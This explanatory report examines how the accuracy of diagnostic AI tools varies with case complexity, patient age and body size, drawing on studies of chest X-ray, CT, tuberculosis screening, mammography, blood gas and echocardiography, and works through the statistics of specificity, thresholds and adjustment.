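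A tool can do badly on a film with several findings even if each finding has only a moderate chance of triggering a false alarm. Suppose a film has four findings, none of them airspace disease, and each independently triggers a false report of it with probability *q*. The tool then correctly reports no airspace disease with probability (1 − *q*)⁴. To reproduce the Danish range of 27 to 69%, *q* would have to fall between about 28% and 9%, because 0.72⁴ is about 0.27 and 0.91⁴ is about 0.69.

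The pneumothorax figures fit this account. Airspace disease appears as a white patch, and many other conditions also whiten the lung. A pneumothorax appears as a thin line with no lung markings beyond it, which few conditions resemble, and specificity for it barely fell. If poor image quality were the only cause, specificity should have fallen noticeably for all three findings. Poor image quality may still contribute, because very sick patients tend to have both more findings and worse images.

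One abnormality can also hide another. Fluid at the bottom of the chest whitens the part of the X-ray where pneumonia might be, so a tool or a person may miss the pneumonia. Such misses lower sensitivity, unlike the false alarms that occur when one abnormality looks like another, which lower specificity.

The training labels are another possible source of false alarms. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 60% of the training films with an effusion also carry the label "airspace disease", but only 10% of the others do. The software can then match more labels by raising the airspace score whenever it detects fluid, even if it detects nothing wrong in the lung. This works well on average but can cause false alarms in patients who have fluid and clear lungs. The Danish figures can't distinguish false alarms caused this way from those caused by imitation. A study could do so by collecting films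 that show an effusion from patients whose lungs were clear on CT.

Radiologists also have information that the tools do not. They have the referral note and often an earlier film, which can show that what looks like a new pneumonia is old scarring. Plesner told Healio that this was why the radiologists did better, and called it pure speculation that AI tools would match them if given the same information. The radiologists who set the reference standard had this information too, so the study compared the tools with radiologists in normal working conditions, not on their reading of the image alone.

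RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes a follow-up study of 1,961 patients by Plesner's group. The group tested whether a commercial tool could identify films with no important findings and leave the rest to radiologists. At thresholds where it caught at least 98% of the abnormal films, the tool correctly cleared 24.5% to 52.7% of the 730 unremarkable ones, with fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports. This seems a sensible use of a tool that does well on simple films. But when the researchers set the threshold so that the tool missed 158 abnormal films, the same number as the reports, its misses were on average more serious. Plesner again suggested that missing clinical context was the likely reason.

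### What a hospital should expect

A tool's overall specificity depends on how many of the hospital's films are complex. Take an invented tool with a specificity of 90% on simple films and 50% on complex ones, and let *c* be the share of complex films among patients without the disease:

overall specificity = (1 − *c*) × 90% + *c* × 50%

If 5% of these films are complex, as they might be at a clinic that mostly X-rays healthy people, the result is 88%. If 40% are complex, as on a hospital ward, it is 74%.

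Doctors on the ward would also learn less from a flag. If 200 of 1,000 patients in each setting have the disease and the tool finds 160 of them, a flag is right 63% of the time in the clinic and 43% on the ward.

A hospital can do this calculation if the study reported specificity separately for simple and complex films. It would need to count the complex films in a sample of its own, which takes a radiologist an afternoon or two. An overall figure alone isn't enough to work out what to expect.

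### Many nodules, faint nodules and large masses

Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, compared radiologists with AI software on chest CT scans from a Japanese university hospital. The study was small, with 102 patients and 353 nodules or masses, and every patient had confirmed or suspected lung cancer. Two radiologists found 90.4% and 94.3% of the nodules, while a Fujifilm product found 89.2% and a Plusman product found 80.2%. The software also gave more false alarms, with 5.3 and 8.0 per scan compared with 1.6 and 3.6 for the radiologists. In one scan, fluid trapped between two lobes of the lung was mistaken for a nodule.

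In Watanabe and colleagues' study, only the Plusman product did significantly worse in patients with ten or more nodules. That supports a narrower claim than their conclusion, which is that AI has trouble when a patient has many nodules and people have trouble with faint ones. The published odds ratios imply that the product found about 105 of 138 nodules in those patients (76%) and 178 of 215 in everyone else (83%). The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other features of the nodules. All 138 nodules came from six patients, and the regression treated them as separate observations, so one unusual scan could account for much of the effect.

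Human readers can also miss nodules that are faint or hidden. One radiologist found about 25 of 34 ground-glass nodules (74%), which look faint on the scan, compared with 294 of 319 solid ones (92%). The same radiologist had much more difficulty finding nodules next to consolidated lung, where fluid or cells have replaced the air, though there were only eight of these. The other radiologist showed no significant weakness of any kind.

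The most surprising result is that the Plusman product missed about nine of the 20 masses measuring 3 centimetres or more, although lesions of that size are not subtle. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the software mistakes large masses for organs or consolidated lung because developers train such products mainly on screening scans, where nodules are typically small and solitary. The hospital's scans also had 5-millimetre slices, which are thicker than those companies usually train on. Thick slices blur small nodules but should have little effect on the detection of a 3-centimetre mass.

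### Two disorders in one blood sample

An arterial blood gas test measures the blood's acidity, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate. The lungs control the carbon dioxide, and the kidneys largely control the bicarbonate. In a mixed disorder, two or more processes disturb this balance at once. For example, a patient with sepsis may produce too much lactic acid while also overbreathing, which removes carbon dioxide and makes the blood less acidic. The two effects can nearly cancel, so a very ill patient can have normal blood acidity.

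In *Structural error asymmetry and harm-weighted analysis of ChatGPT versus ICU Physicians*, Gulen, Gözden and colleagues (2026) gave 50 such cases from a Turkish intensive care unit to ChatGPT and to intensive care doctors. An expert panel supplied the reference diagnoses. ChatGPT recognised 15 of the 24 mixed disorders (63%) and the doctors 23 (96%). With only 24 cases, the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's figure runs from about 43% to 79%. ChatGPT called four of the mixed disorders normal, an error the doctors never made.

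ChatGPT did better than the doctors on the other 26 patients, who had one disorder or none, diagnosing 21 correctly to the doctors' 18. The doctors wrongly diagnosed mixed disorders in seven of these patients and ChatGPT in three, so part of the doctors' success with mixed disorders came from their readiness to diagnose them. That may be the right habit in intensive care, where missing a second disorder could delay treatment. Gulen and colleagues scored each error by its likely harm, using weights set beforehand, and ChatGPT's average score was about three times as high as the doctors'. Over all 50 cases, the doctors were right 82% of the time and ChatGPT 72%, a difference that chance could explain.

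ChatGPT received the reason for admission, the ventilator settings, other illnesses and laboratory results along with the blood gas, so missing context cannot explain its errors here. The errors may be due to the model used, GPT-4o, which was already an older model when the researchers used it in August and September 2025.

### Ambiguous hips

Hip-Agent looks up passages in a library of orthopaedic texts and passes them to DeepSeek-R1, a language model. Long, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment*, tested it on 74 past cases from one Chinese hospital. It was right in 94.4% of the easy cases, 92.0% of the moderate ones and 46.2% of the complex ones. Senior consultants scored 84.6% on the complex cases and trainees 65.4%.

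There were only 13 complex cases, and the system got six right. The confidence interval runs from 14.8% to 77.5%, so the system could be nearly useless on such cases or better than the trainees.

Long and colleagues also used "complex" in an unusual sense. They excluded patients with more than one type of hip disease, so none of the 13 had a mixed disorder. An expert panel called a case complex if, for example, its features fitted several diagnoses or the scan did not match the symptoms. The same panel set the reference diagnosis, which is probably least certain in these cases. A panel of consultants is also likely to agree with other consultants, which may explain some of the gap between the consultants and the system.

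### An AI that did well on hard cases

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, shows no such decline. Microsoft AI announced the results on 22 October 2026 in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

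*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the simulation works. Each case opens with a two- or three-sentence description, such as one of a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever and failing lungs. The system or the physician can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers, revealing only what the question or test would have uncovered. A second language model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores 4 or more, meaning that treatment would be largely unchanged.

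MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one tracks the cost and one checks the work. In 2025, it scored 81.9% using OpenAI's o3 with no budget limit. With a plain prompt, o3 scored 78.6%, so most of the ability came from the model.

The *New England Journal* cases are published, so a model could have seen the answers in training. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases until they had finished designing the system, and the models' training data ended before most of these were published. The system did about as well on these cases as on the earlier ones, so memorization is unlikely to explain its results.

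The table sets these results beside the smaller studies. Each row gives the percentage of nodules found or cases diagnosed correctly.

| What made the cases harder | AI, easier cases | AI, harder cases | People, easier cases | People, harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or more nodules (Watanabe and colleagues; Plusman product, first radiologist) | 83% | 76% | 88% | 93% |
| Faint nodules (Watanabe and colleagues; Fujifilm product, first radiologist) | 90% | 82% | 92% | 74% |
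| Mixed disorders (Gulen and colleagues) | 81% | 63% | 69% | 96% |
| Ambiguous features, compared with moderate cases (Long and colleagues; consultants) | 92% | 46% | 95% | 85% |
| Published puzzle cases, compared with emergency cases (Microsoft AI; physicians with references) | 80% | 83% | 47% | 36% |

People's performance held up well when a patient had many nodules or two disorders, but less well when the lesion was faint or the disease rare. The AI did worse on the harder cases in every row but the last. However, the Fujifilm product's drop on faint nodules was not statistically significant, and the first four rows rest on few cases. The Microsoft result rests on far more cases, which makes it stronger evidence.

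### Why complexity hurt the image tools and not this system

The most important difference is probably in what "complex" means. On a crowded X-ray, findings overlap and make each other harder to judge. The Microsoft cases are written descriptions. If one mentions enlarged lymph nodes on a scan, a radiologist has already found them and distinguished them from everything else on the image, so an additional finding is another clue. A rare disease with six odd features may be easier to name than one with two if the reader has encountered it before, and a large language model has been trained on descriptions of far more diseases than any generalist has seen.

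ChatGPT and Hip-Agent also worked from written cases but did worse on the hard ones, so written input alone doesn't keep performance steady as cases get harder. Those systems had to answer from a fixed summary, whereas MAI-DxO could ask for more information. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had swallowed hand sanitiser. With a plain prompt, o3 settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and got the case wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any test, and the patient admitted swallowing it.

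Results also depend on the strength of the model. GPT-4o, the model in the blood gas study, also took Microsoft's 2025 test, where it could ask any question it chose. It scored 49.3%, against 78.6% for o3. o3 also spent far more on tests, an estimated $7,850 per case compared with $2,745, so part of its advantage came from gathering more information before deciding. Because the blood gas study used the weaker model, it doesn't establish the limit of what current language models can do with mixed disorders. Finding that out would require repeating the test with a newer model.

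The Microsoft study also could not measure false positives, the Danish tools' main error, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. Every patient in the *New England Journal* cases has something wrong, usually something remarkable, so a system that suspected a rare disease in every tired patient would not lose marks for it. The grading also counts an answer as wrong if it adds an unrelated diagnosis to the correct one. This suits cases with a single diagnosis, but it makes the scores little guide to how a system would handle a patient with heart failure, pneumonia and a failing kidney, whose doctor needs the whole list. Such combinations become more common with age.

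These results are compatible because they concern different tasks. The Danish tools were poor at deciding which of many possible findings were absent from an image that showed several. MAI-DxO is very good at diagnosing a puzzling illness once others have described the findings.

### Do simulated cases carry over to patients?

There are good reasons to expect some of the ability to carry over. The system has to decide what to ask, as a doctor does, which earlier tests did not require because they presented the whole case at once. Its score of 80% on the emergency cases suggests that its ability is not limited to rare conditions. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's model o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, some of which used real emergency department cases.

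The simulation is tidier than a clinic, however, because its answers come in clinical language, while a real patient may forget the hand sanitiser or deny it. When the system orders a test that the patient never had, a language model makes up a plausible result using the case file, which includes the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues had physicians check 508 of the model's answers for hints. They flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave the diagnosis away. This check can't show whether the made-up results match what a laboratory would have found.

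Language models in general may also still struggle with competing diagnoses. M3 Global Research cites a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* which found that the models tend to settle on a diagnosis too early when several are possible. To address this, Microsoft's design assigns one of its five roles to argue against the leading diagnosis.

The size of the gap between the system and the physicians is less certain than the system's score. In the 2025 version, the physicians were 21 generalists who worked alone, spent about 12 minutes on a case and could not look anything up. Allowing references in the 2026 study raised physicians' accuracy from 22% to 36%. In practice, a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist, but Microsoft did not test specialist teams.

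The simulated cases cannot show whether patients would be better off with MAI-DxO. Microsoft plans a prospective study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft has given no start date.

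## Older patients

Researchers can easily split a study's results by age because it appears on every patient's record, but interpreting the split is harder. An 80-year-old's chest X-ray differs from a 30-year-old's because of decades of infections, falls and operations, and sometimes because the older patient could not stand for the X-ray. Imaging software often receives only the image, without a date of birth. If such software makes more errors in older patients, the cause must be differences in their bodies, diseases or images, and several can act at once.

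### What changes with age

The table gives the effect that each change would probably have on an AI's accuracy.

| More common with age | How it can cause errors | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other diseases in the same organ | They resemble the target disease or hide it | Lower | Lower |
| Old fractures and scars | They resemble a new injury or an active infection | Little change | Lower |
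| Thinner bone | Fracture lines are fainter | Lower | Little change |
| Brain shrinkage | The fluid spaces around the brain widen, and a thin layer of old blood looks much like them | Lower | Lower |
| Pacemakers, artificial joints and other implants | Metal covers part of an X-ray and causes streaks on CT | Lower | Lower |
| Images taken lying down or at the bedside | Blur, skin folds and a heart that looks enlarged | Lower | Lower |

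Ageing can also make an AI's task easier. Older patients may have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect and so raises sensitivity. If a disease becomes more common with age, the positive predictive value tends to rise too.

The rows on bone, brain and implants are inferences from how each looks on a scan. Researchers have tested some of these inferences. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI-based products* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) lists studies of bone and brain software that report accuracy by age.

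The Danish chest X-ray study, whose patients had a median age of 72, provides direct evidence on bedside images. Patients who cannot stand usually have an anteroposterior film, in which the beam enters from the front. According to RSNA, specificity for airspace disease and pneumothorax was lower on these films than on standard ones. One of the four products did not analyze anteroposterior films for pleural effusions, although these films made up nearly a quarter of the sample.

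### Accuracy by age

*Deep learning computer-aided detection system for pneumonia in febrile neutropenia patients* reports on 525 people who had a fever and too few of the white blood cells that fight bacteria. The AI's sensitivity for pneumonia was 86.2% in patients under 60 and 90.0% in those aged 60 or over, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its specificity was 79.8% in the younger group and 52.7% in the older, so it falsely flagged nearly half of the older patients who didn't have pneumonia.

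The AUROC hardly reflects this. It was 0.906 in younger patients and 0.867 in older ones, a gap that chance could explain. The likely reason is that older patients had higher scores whether or not they had pneumonia. If everyone's score rises, the ranking within the group changes little, but more patients without pneumonia end up above a fixed threshold.

The largest comparisons concern tuberculosis. Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)*, ran five commercial products on the chest X-rays of 23,954 people aged 15 or over at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Nearly all of them had symptoms. Everyone also had Xpert, a sputum test that detects the bacterium's DNA, so the reference standard did not depend on how anyone had read the X-ray.

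Overall AUROCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.91, and all five products outperformed the three radiologists who read the films. All five also did worse in people over 60 than in those aged 15 to 25 or 25 to 60, by margins too large to be plausibly due to chance. In a separate community screening programme, *Applicability of artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection (AI–CAD) for pulmonary tuberculosis* reports an AUROC of 0.91 in people under 65 and 0.80 in those 65 and over.

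The radiologists in Dhaka had the same difficulty. In *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) used 12,890 X-rays from the same centres. The radiologists' specificity was 75.6% in the youngest group, 66.2% in the middle group and 47.9% in the oldest, while their sensitivity fell only from 89.4% to 84.5%.

Tuberculosis was also less common among the older people who came to the centres, with Xpert detecting it in 25% of those under 25 and 12% of those aged 60 or over. Given these shares and the radiologists' accuracy, a positive reading would have been right about 55% of the time in the youngest group and 18% in the oldest.

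The 2022 study also compared two versions of CAD4TB and two of qXR. The newer versions did better than their predecessors in older people, but still worse than they did in younger people. The World Health Organization has since approved six tuberculosis products, after an open call in 2024 and an independent assessment, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*. Because the software has changed since the study, the age gap in the versions now on sale may differ in size from the one found in Dhaka.

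*Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* (Mungai, Ong‘angò and colleagues, 2022) analysed 61,848 X-rays from a national survey in Kenya with version 6 of CAD4TB, which is no longer sold. At a single threshold set to give 95% sensitivity overall, specificity was 83%. Sensitivity was 98 to 100% among people aged 41 or over, but specificity was only about 38 to 70% across the older age groups and people with previous tuberculosis. Only about 15% of participants gave sputum, so these figures depend on a statistical model that estimated how many of the others had the disease.

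*Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm* (Nguyen, Ren and colleagues, 2024) examined only false alarms in breast cancer screening. An FDA-authorised AI scored images from 4,855 women whose breast tomosynthesis (a mammogram built up from many thin layers) had been negative and who had no cancer diagnosis in the next two years. Compared with women aged 51 to 60, the odds ratio for a false alarm was 1.9 at ages 71 to 80 and 0.6 at ages 41 to 50. If 10% of women aged 51 to 60 had a false alarm (an invented figure), these ratios would mean about 17% of the oldest group and 6% of the youngest. Since none of the women had cancer, the study cannot show whether the AI also found more cancers in older women.

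One possible cause is calcium in the walls of breast arteries, which becomes more common with age and can look like the calcium deposits that some cancers produce. RSNA published an example of a healthy 59-year-old whose mammogram scored 96 because the AI marked calcified arteries as suspicious.

The same AI also estimated each woman's risk of developing cancer within a year, and for this estimate the odds ratio for a false positive was 3.5 at ages 61 to 70. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because breast cancer becomes more common with age. A correct risk estimate should therefore rise too, and most women at raised risk will still not develop cancer within the year.

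Some comparisons show no loss with age. The pneumonia tool's sensitivity did not fall in older patients, and in Kenya sensitivity was highest in the older groups. In Dhaka, the Lunit product did about as well in patients aged 25 to 60 as in those under 25. A loss of specificity late in life recurs across these studies, including among the Dhaka radiologists.

### Is it age, or what comes with age?

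Suppose an AI's specificity depends only on whether a person has another lung condition, not on age. The table below gives invented figures for 2,000 people without tuberculosis.

| Age | Cleared, no other lung condition | Cleared, another lung condition | Cleared, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 810 of 900 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 870 of 1,000 (87%) |
| 60 and over | 360 of 400 (90%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) |

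Among patients with another lung condition, and among those without one, the AI is equally accurate in both age groups. Its overall specificity is 15 percentage points lower in the older group because 60% of older patients have another lung condition, compared with 10% of younger patients.

Adjustment removes this kind of difference by comparing groups as if they had the same mix of illness. In the whole table, 35% of people have another lung condition. With that mix, the figure for both age groups is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 60%, or 79.5%.

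The published studies contain enough information to test some explanations in this way. Scarring from earlier tuberculosis is an obvious possible explanation in Dhaka, where all five products did worse in people who had had the disease. The radiologists' specificity was 67.2% in people without a history of tuberculosis and 37.6% in people with one. About 16% of the over-60s had been treated for tuberculosis. If this were the only reason age mattered, the radiologists' specificity in the over-60s should have been about 62%, but it was 48%. People aged 25 to 60 were almost as likely to have been treated (15%), so earlier tuberculosis cannot explain much of the gap between the two age groups.

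Other abnormalities are a more likely explanation for the gap in specificity. The radiologists called 27% of the older people's films abnormal but not tuberculosis, compared with 13% in the middle group. They called only 18% of the older people's films normal. Some of the abnormalities may be scars from undiagnosed tuberculosis. A direct test would compare the AI's specificity in older and younger people whose films the radiologists had called normal. In Dhaka, 936 people aged 60 or over had such films, enough for a useful comparison. If the gap disappeared in this comparison, visible lung changes would be the likely explanation.

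The pneumonia study allows a similar check on whether bedside X-rays explain the lower specificity in older patients. Specificity was 79.5% with a fixed scanner and 63.3% with a portable one, but 53% in older patients. Even if every older patient had been X-rayed with the portable scanner, the scanner alone would have lowered their specificity only to about 63%, so something else about them must have contributed. The scanner figures probably also include some effect of illness, because hospitals use portable scanners for patients who are too sick to move.

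An age gap that remains after adjustment does not prove that age itself is the cause. The invented table records "another lung condition" only as yes or no. In real data, an older person with that label may have three conditions and a younger person one mild one, so adjusting for the label would remove only part of the effect of illness.

Adjustment can also widen a gap. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted their odds ratios for breast density and for race and ethnicity. The AI's risk score gave more false positives in women with extremely dense breasts, and breasts usually become less dense with age. Lower density therefore tends to reduce false positives in older women, so the unadjusted odds ratio for age on the risk score was probably lower than the adjusted ratio of 3.5.

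The illnesses that can distort comparisons between age groups also vary by country. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) found that CAD4TB had an AUROC of 0.76 in South Africans with HIV and 0.85 in those without it. HIV in South Africa is more common in working-age adults than in the elderly, so it could lower accuracy in younger people and partly mask a loss of accuracy in older ones.

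### Which figure a geriatric ward needs

A geriatric ward has to plan for patients who also have scars, heart failure and artificial hips. If its patients were like those in the invented table, 28 of every 100 without tuberculosis would get a false alarm, and the ward would need enough staff and sputum tests to follow them up. The adjusted specificity of 79.5% applies to a mix of patients that the ward doesn't have, so planning with it would prepare the ward for only about 20 of those 28 false alarms.

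The ward's patients may be sicker than the older people in the study. If so, the ward can reweight the study's figures for each level of illness, as with simple and complex X-rays. For example, if 80% of its patients had another lung condition, specificity would be 66%.

A manufacturer needs the adjusted comparison to decide whether to collect more images of old people or of scarred lungs. A doctor seeing a fit 80-year-old should also look at the figure for people without other lung conditions, 90% in the example, and not assume that the AI will perform poorly because of the patient's age.

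### "Over 60" is a wide band

Lungs don't change abruptly at 60. In the Kenyan survey, clinical officers (health workers with a week's intensive training in reading X-rays) called the following shares of films normal:

| Age | 15–24 | 25–34 | 35–44 | 45–54 | 55–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films called normal | 93% | 88% | 82% | 75% | 63% | 45% |

The steepest drop is between the last two bands, and the last one has no upper limit. A study that puts everyone over 60 in one group mixes people of 62 with people of 90. The younger members usually dominate the average because there are more of them and they can reach a screening centre more easily. Suppose that 1,000 people over 60 without tuberculosis include 50 over 85, and that specificity is 75% in the younger 950 and 45% in the oldest 50. The study would report a specificity of 73.5%, and readers could not tell from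 that figure that most of the over-85s had received a false alarm.

The age bands also differ between studies. The older group begins at 60 in the Dhaka study, 65 in the community programme and 40 in a Ugandan study. Nguyen and colleagues' highest reported band ends at 80. Reporting results by decade of age, with the number of patients in each, would make the studies easier to compare, although the oldest decades would often contain too few people with the disease to estimate sensitivity precisely.

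### Should the threshold depend on age?

A single threshold can flag a larger share of older people than younger people, even when similar shares of both have confirmed tuberculosis. In Uganda, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) screened 52,835 people with portable X-ray machines and qXR, and asked those with raised scores for sputum (*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*). They confirmed tuberculosis in 0.7% of people under 40 and 0.8% of people aged 40 or over, but 26% of the older group scored at least 0.1, compared with 9% of the younger group.

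The manufacturer recommends a threshold of 0.5. Among people with a valid sputum result, 750 under 40 scored 0.5 or higher, and 170 of them (23%) had tuberculosis. In the older group, 1,880 scored that high, and 157 of them (8%) had tuberculosis. Of everyone screened, about 2% of younger people and 7% of older people would have had a false alarm. Even among people who scored 0.9 or higher, tuberculosis was less common in the older group (16%) than in the younger group (37%).

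A programme that can afford only a limited number of sputum tests finds the most tuberculosis by testing the people most likely to have it. The same score means a lower probability of tuberculosis in an older person, which is an argument for age-specific thresholds. For each age and sex group, Sung and colleagues looked for the score at which about 2% of people would test positive. It was 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for older women.

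These four thresholds gave a slightly higher sensitivity, 76.9%, than the 75.0% from a single threshold of 0.65 with the same specificity. The p-value was 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 limit, and the gain was no longer statistically significant when the researchers aimed for 1% instead of 2%. They also chose the thresholds and measured the gain on the same people, which tends to overstate the gain. Thresholds based on age alone did not help, with a sensitivity of 76.6% compared with 77.2% for the matching single threshold. Raising the threshold for older people misses more of their cases, and in Uganda the extra cases found among younger people did not make up for them.

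The main objection to raising the threshold is that it would miss cases. Among women of all ages, 14 of the 93 confirmed cases had scores between 0.5 and 0.89. Any of these 14 women aged 40 or over would go untested under the new threshold, although the manufacturer's threshold would have flagged them. Testing everyone whose probability is at least 2% also assumes that finding one case justifies 49 negative tests at every age. If tuberculosis is more likely to kill a frail person of 80, finding it early is more valuable, and that person should be tested at a lower probability. This could remove the reason for raising the threshold, depending on how much more valuable early detection is.

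Changing the threshold also cannot improve how well a tool ranks patients. In the pneumonia study, where the AUROC was similar in both age groups, a higher threshold for older patients could recover much of the lost specificity but would lower sensitivity somewhat. In the community tuberculosis programme, the AUROC was 0.80 in older people and 0.91 in younger ones. No threshold would make that tool equally accurate in both groups, because raising it would miss more cases and lowering it would cause more false alarms.

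Separate thresholds also raise practical objections. With an age cut-off of 40, two people with the same score and birthdays a week apart could get different care. Software updates can make the thresholds obsolete. In Dhaka, the CAD4TB score that gave 90% sensitivity fell from 62 to 50 between versions 6 and 7. A programme with four thresholds would have to check all four after each update, with fewer cases for each than it would have for a single threshold.

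Mungai and colleagues still recommend thresholds adapted to the person, because specificity was so low in Kenya's older groups. That is reasonable where sputum tests are scarce and a programme has enough local data to set the thresholds, but the Ugandan results suggest against using age alone. Elsewhere, addressing the causes of low specificity would be better. Mungai and colleagues also suggest training the software on more images from older people, or adding a second test such as C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. Qin and colleagues want manufacturers to give the software basic clinical information. An earlier X-ray would help most with old scars, but few people screened in Ugandan markets are likely to have one.

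## Body size, skin tone and unusual anatomy

Age, weight, skin tone and unusual anatomy can all affect a diagnostic AI. Every record includes the patient's age, but weight is sometimes missing, skin tone usually is, and few records mention an extra rib unless someone looked for one. Body size, breast density and skin tone change the image or tracing the software receives. An extra rib or a metal screw may be absent from the software's training data.

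### How the body changes the signal

An X-ray machine sends a beam through the body and records what comes out on the other side. About 3.5 centimetres of soft tissue stop or deflect half of the beam, so an extra 7 centimetres let through only a quarter as much. If one point on the detector receives *N* X-rays on average, the number varies at random by about √*N*, so the noise is 1/√*N* of the signal. A quarter of the X-rays gives twice the relative noise, which makes the image grainier. Larger bodies also scatter more X-rays, which adds a grey haze to the image and reduces its contrast.

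Radiographers can compensate with a stronger or more penetrating beam, but this can expose the patient to more radiation, and more penetrating X-rays show less difference between tissues. According to *Tripartite strategy for dual reduction of radiation and iodine dose*, CT scans of the heart's arteries in obese patients typically use 120 to 140 kilovolts and give a radiation dose above 5 millisieverts. Many CT scans also rely on an injected dye, which is more dilute in a larger volume of blood. *Can the Complexity of Diagnosing Pulmonary Embolism in Patients With Obesity* concludes that doctors are more likely to miss clots in the lungs if they don't adjust the dose of dye to the patient's weight.

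Soft tissue weakens ultrasound by roughly 0.5 decibels per centimetre for each megahertz of frequency, both on the way in and on the way back. At 3 megahertz, 3 extra centimetres of tissue add 6 centimetres of travel and 9 decibels of loss, which leaves about an eighth of the echo's intensity. Amplifying the echo also amplifies the noise, and a lower frequency reaches deeper but shows less detail.

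An ECG measures voltages on the skin, which are smaller when more tissue separates the electrodes from the heart. Doctors have long used tall ECG waves as a sign of a thickened left ventricle. *Clinically interpretable electrovectorcardiographic machine learning criteria* cites a study in which one rule based on wave height flagged 31% of normal-weight patients but only 11 to 16% of overweight and obese ones. In obese people, the standard rules often detect no more than 20% of thickened ventricles, even after correcting for body size.

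Tumours can be hard to see on a mammogram because they absorb X-rays to a similar degree as glandular tissue, so both look white, while fat looks dark. Radiologists grade breast density in four categories, from almost entirely fatty to extremely dense. *A systematic approach to study the effects of acquisition parameters* reports that mammography detects 85.7% of cancers in the least dense category and 61.0% in the densest. About 48% of screened women fall into the two densest categories. Density tends to rise as weight falls, according to *Artificial intelligence and consistency in patient care*, so thinner women often have mammograms that are harder to read.

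Skin tone affects what a photograph shows. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs blue and green light more strongly than red. Inflamed skin looks red because blood near the surface absorbs green light. In dark skin, melanin already absorbs much of the green, so a rash stands out less. A camera that sets its exposure automatically may also brighten dark skin until a pale patch loses its detail. Pigment has no comparable effect on X-rays or ultrasound.

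### Worse images and unfamiliar images

Images of larger patients can be of lower quality, which leaves both doctors and AI with less information. They can also look unlike the images the AI was trained on, even if they contain all the information a doctor needs.

In *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026) tested two AIs on 1,353 heart ultrasound studies from a Boston hospital. The AIs estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Their average errors were 6.6 and 6.3 percentage points. The researchers sorted the scans into groups of similar images and looked for groups with larger errors. Both AIs did badly on poor-quality views, as one would expect. They also did badly on scans made with a contrast agent, even though cardiologists usually find these images better because the agent makes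 the edges of the heart easier to see.

The odds of obesity were 2.57 times as high in the contrast group as among the other studies. Some obese patients therefore had scans that staff had improved with contrast, and the AIs misread them. Training the AIs on more contrast scans might help, but a sharper ultrasound machine would not necessarily do so.

Comparing AI with human readers on the same images can help separate the two problems. *AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection* (Sun, Fan and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using CT scans of 243 people with chest injuries at a Chinese emergency department. In the top three ribs, AI correctly judged 60% of the possible fractures and pairs of radiologists 39%. In the seventh to ninth ribs, the figures were 78% and 59%. Since both did worse near the top, fractures there are probably harder to see.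 Patients averaged 69 years old where the AI was wrong and 64 where it was right. The radiologists did about equally well at all ages, so older people's scans evidently contained enough information for a diagnosis.

A worse image does not always make an AI less accurate. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) simulated chest X-rays taken at lower radiation doses and used software to restore them. Measured image quality fell as the noise increased, but the diagnostic AI's accuracy stayed fairly stable. An enlarged heart, for example, is still recognisable in a grainy picture. However, simulated noise reproduces only part of a large body's effect on an X-ray, because it leaves out scatter and the different shape of the chest.

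### Accuracy by body mass index

Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Doctors usually call a BMI of 25 or more overweight and 30 or more obese.

Given the physics, ultrasound AI should do worse in patients with a high BMI. *A deep learning model for classifying left ventricular enlargement* (Malins, Anisuzzaman and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the Mayo Clinic with an AI that detects an enlarged left ventricle. The AI has to estimate the ventricle's size relative to the patient's body without receiving height or weight. The table gives its AUROC for any enlargement.

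| Patients | BMI under 25 | BMI 25 to under 30 | BMI 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota and Wisconsin | 0.901 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| Arizona | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.931 |
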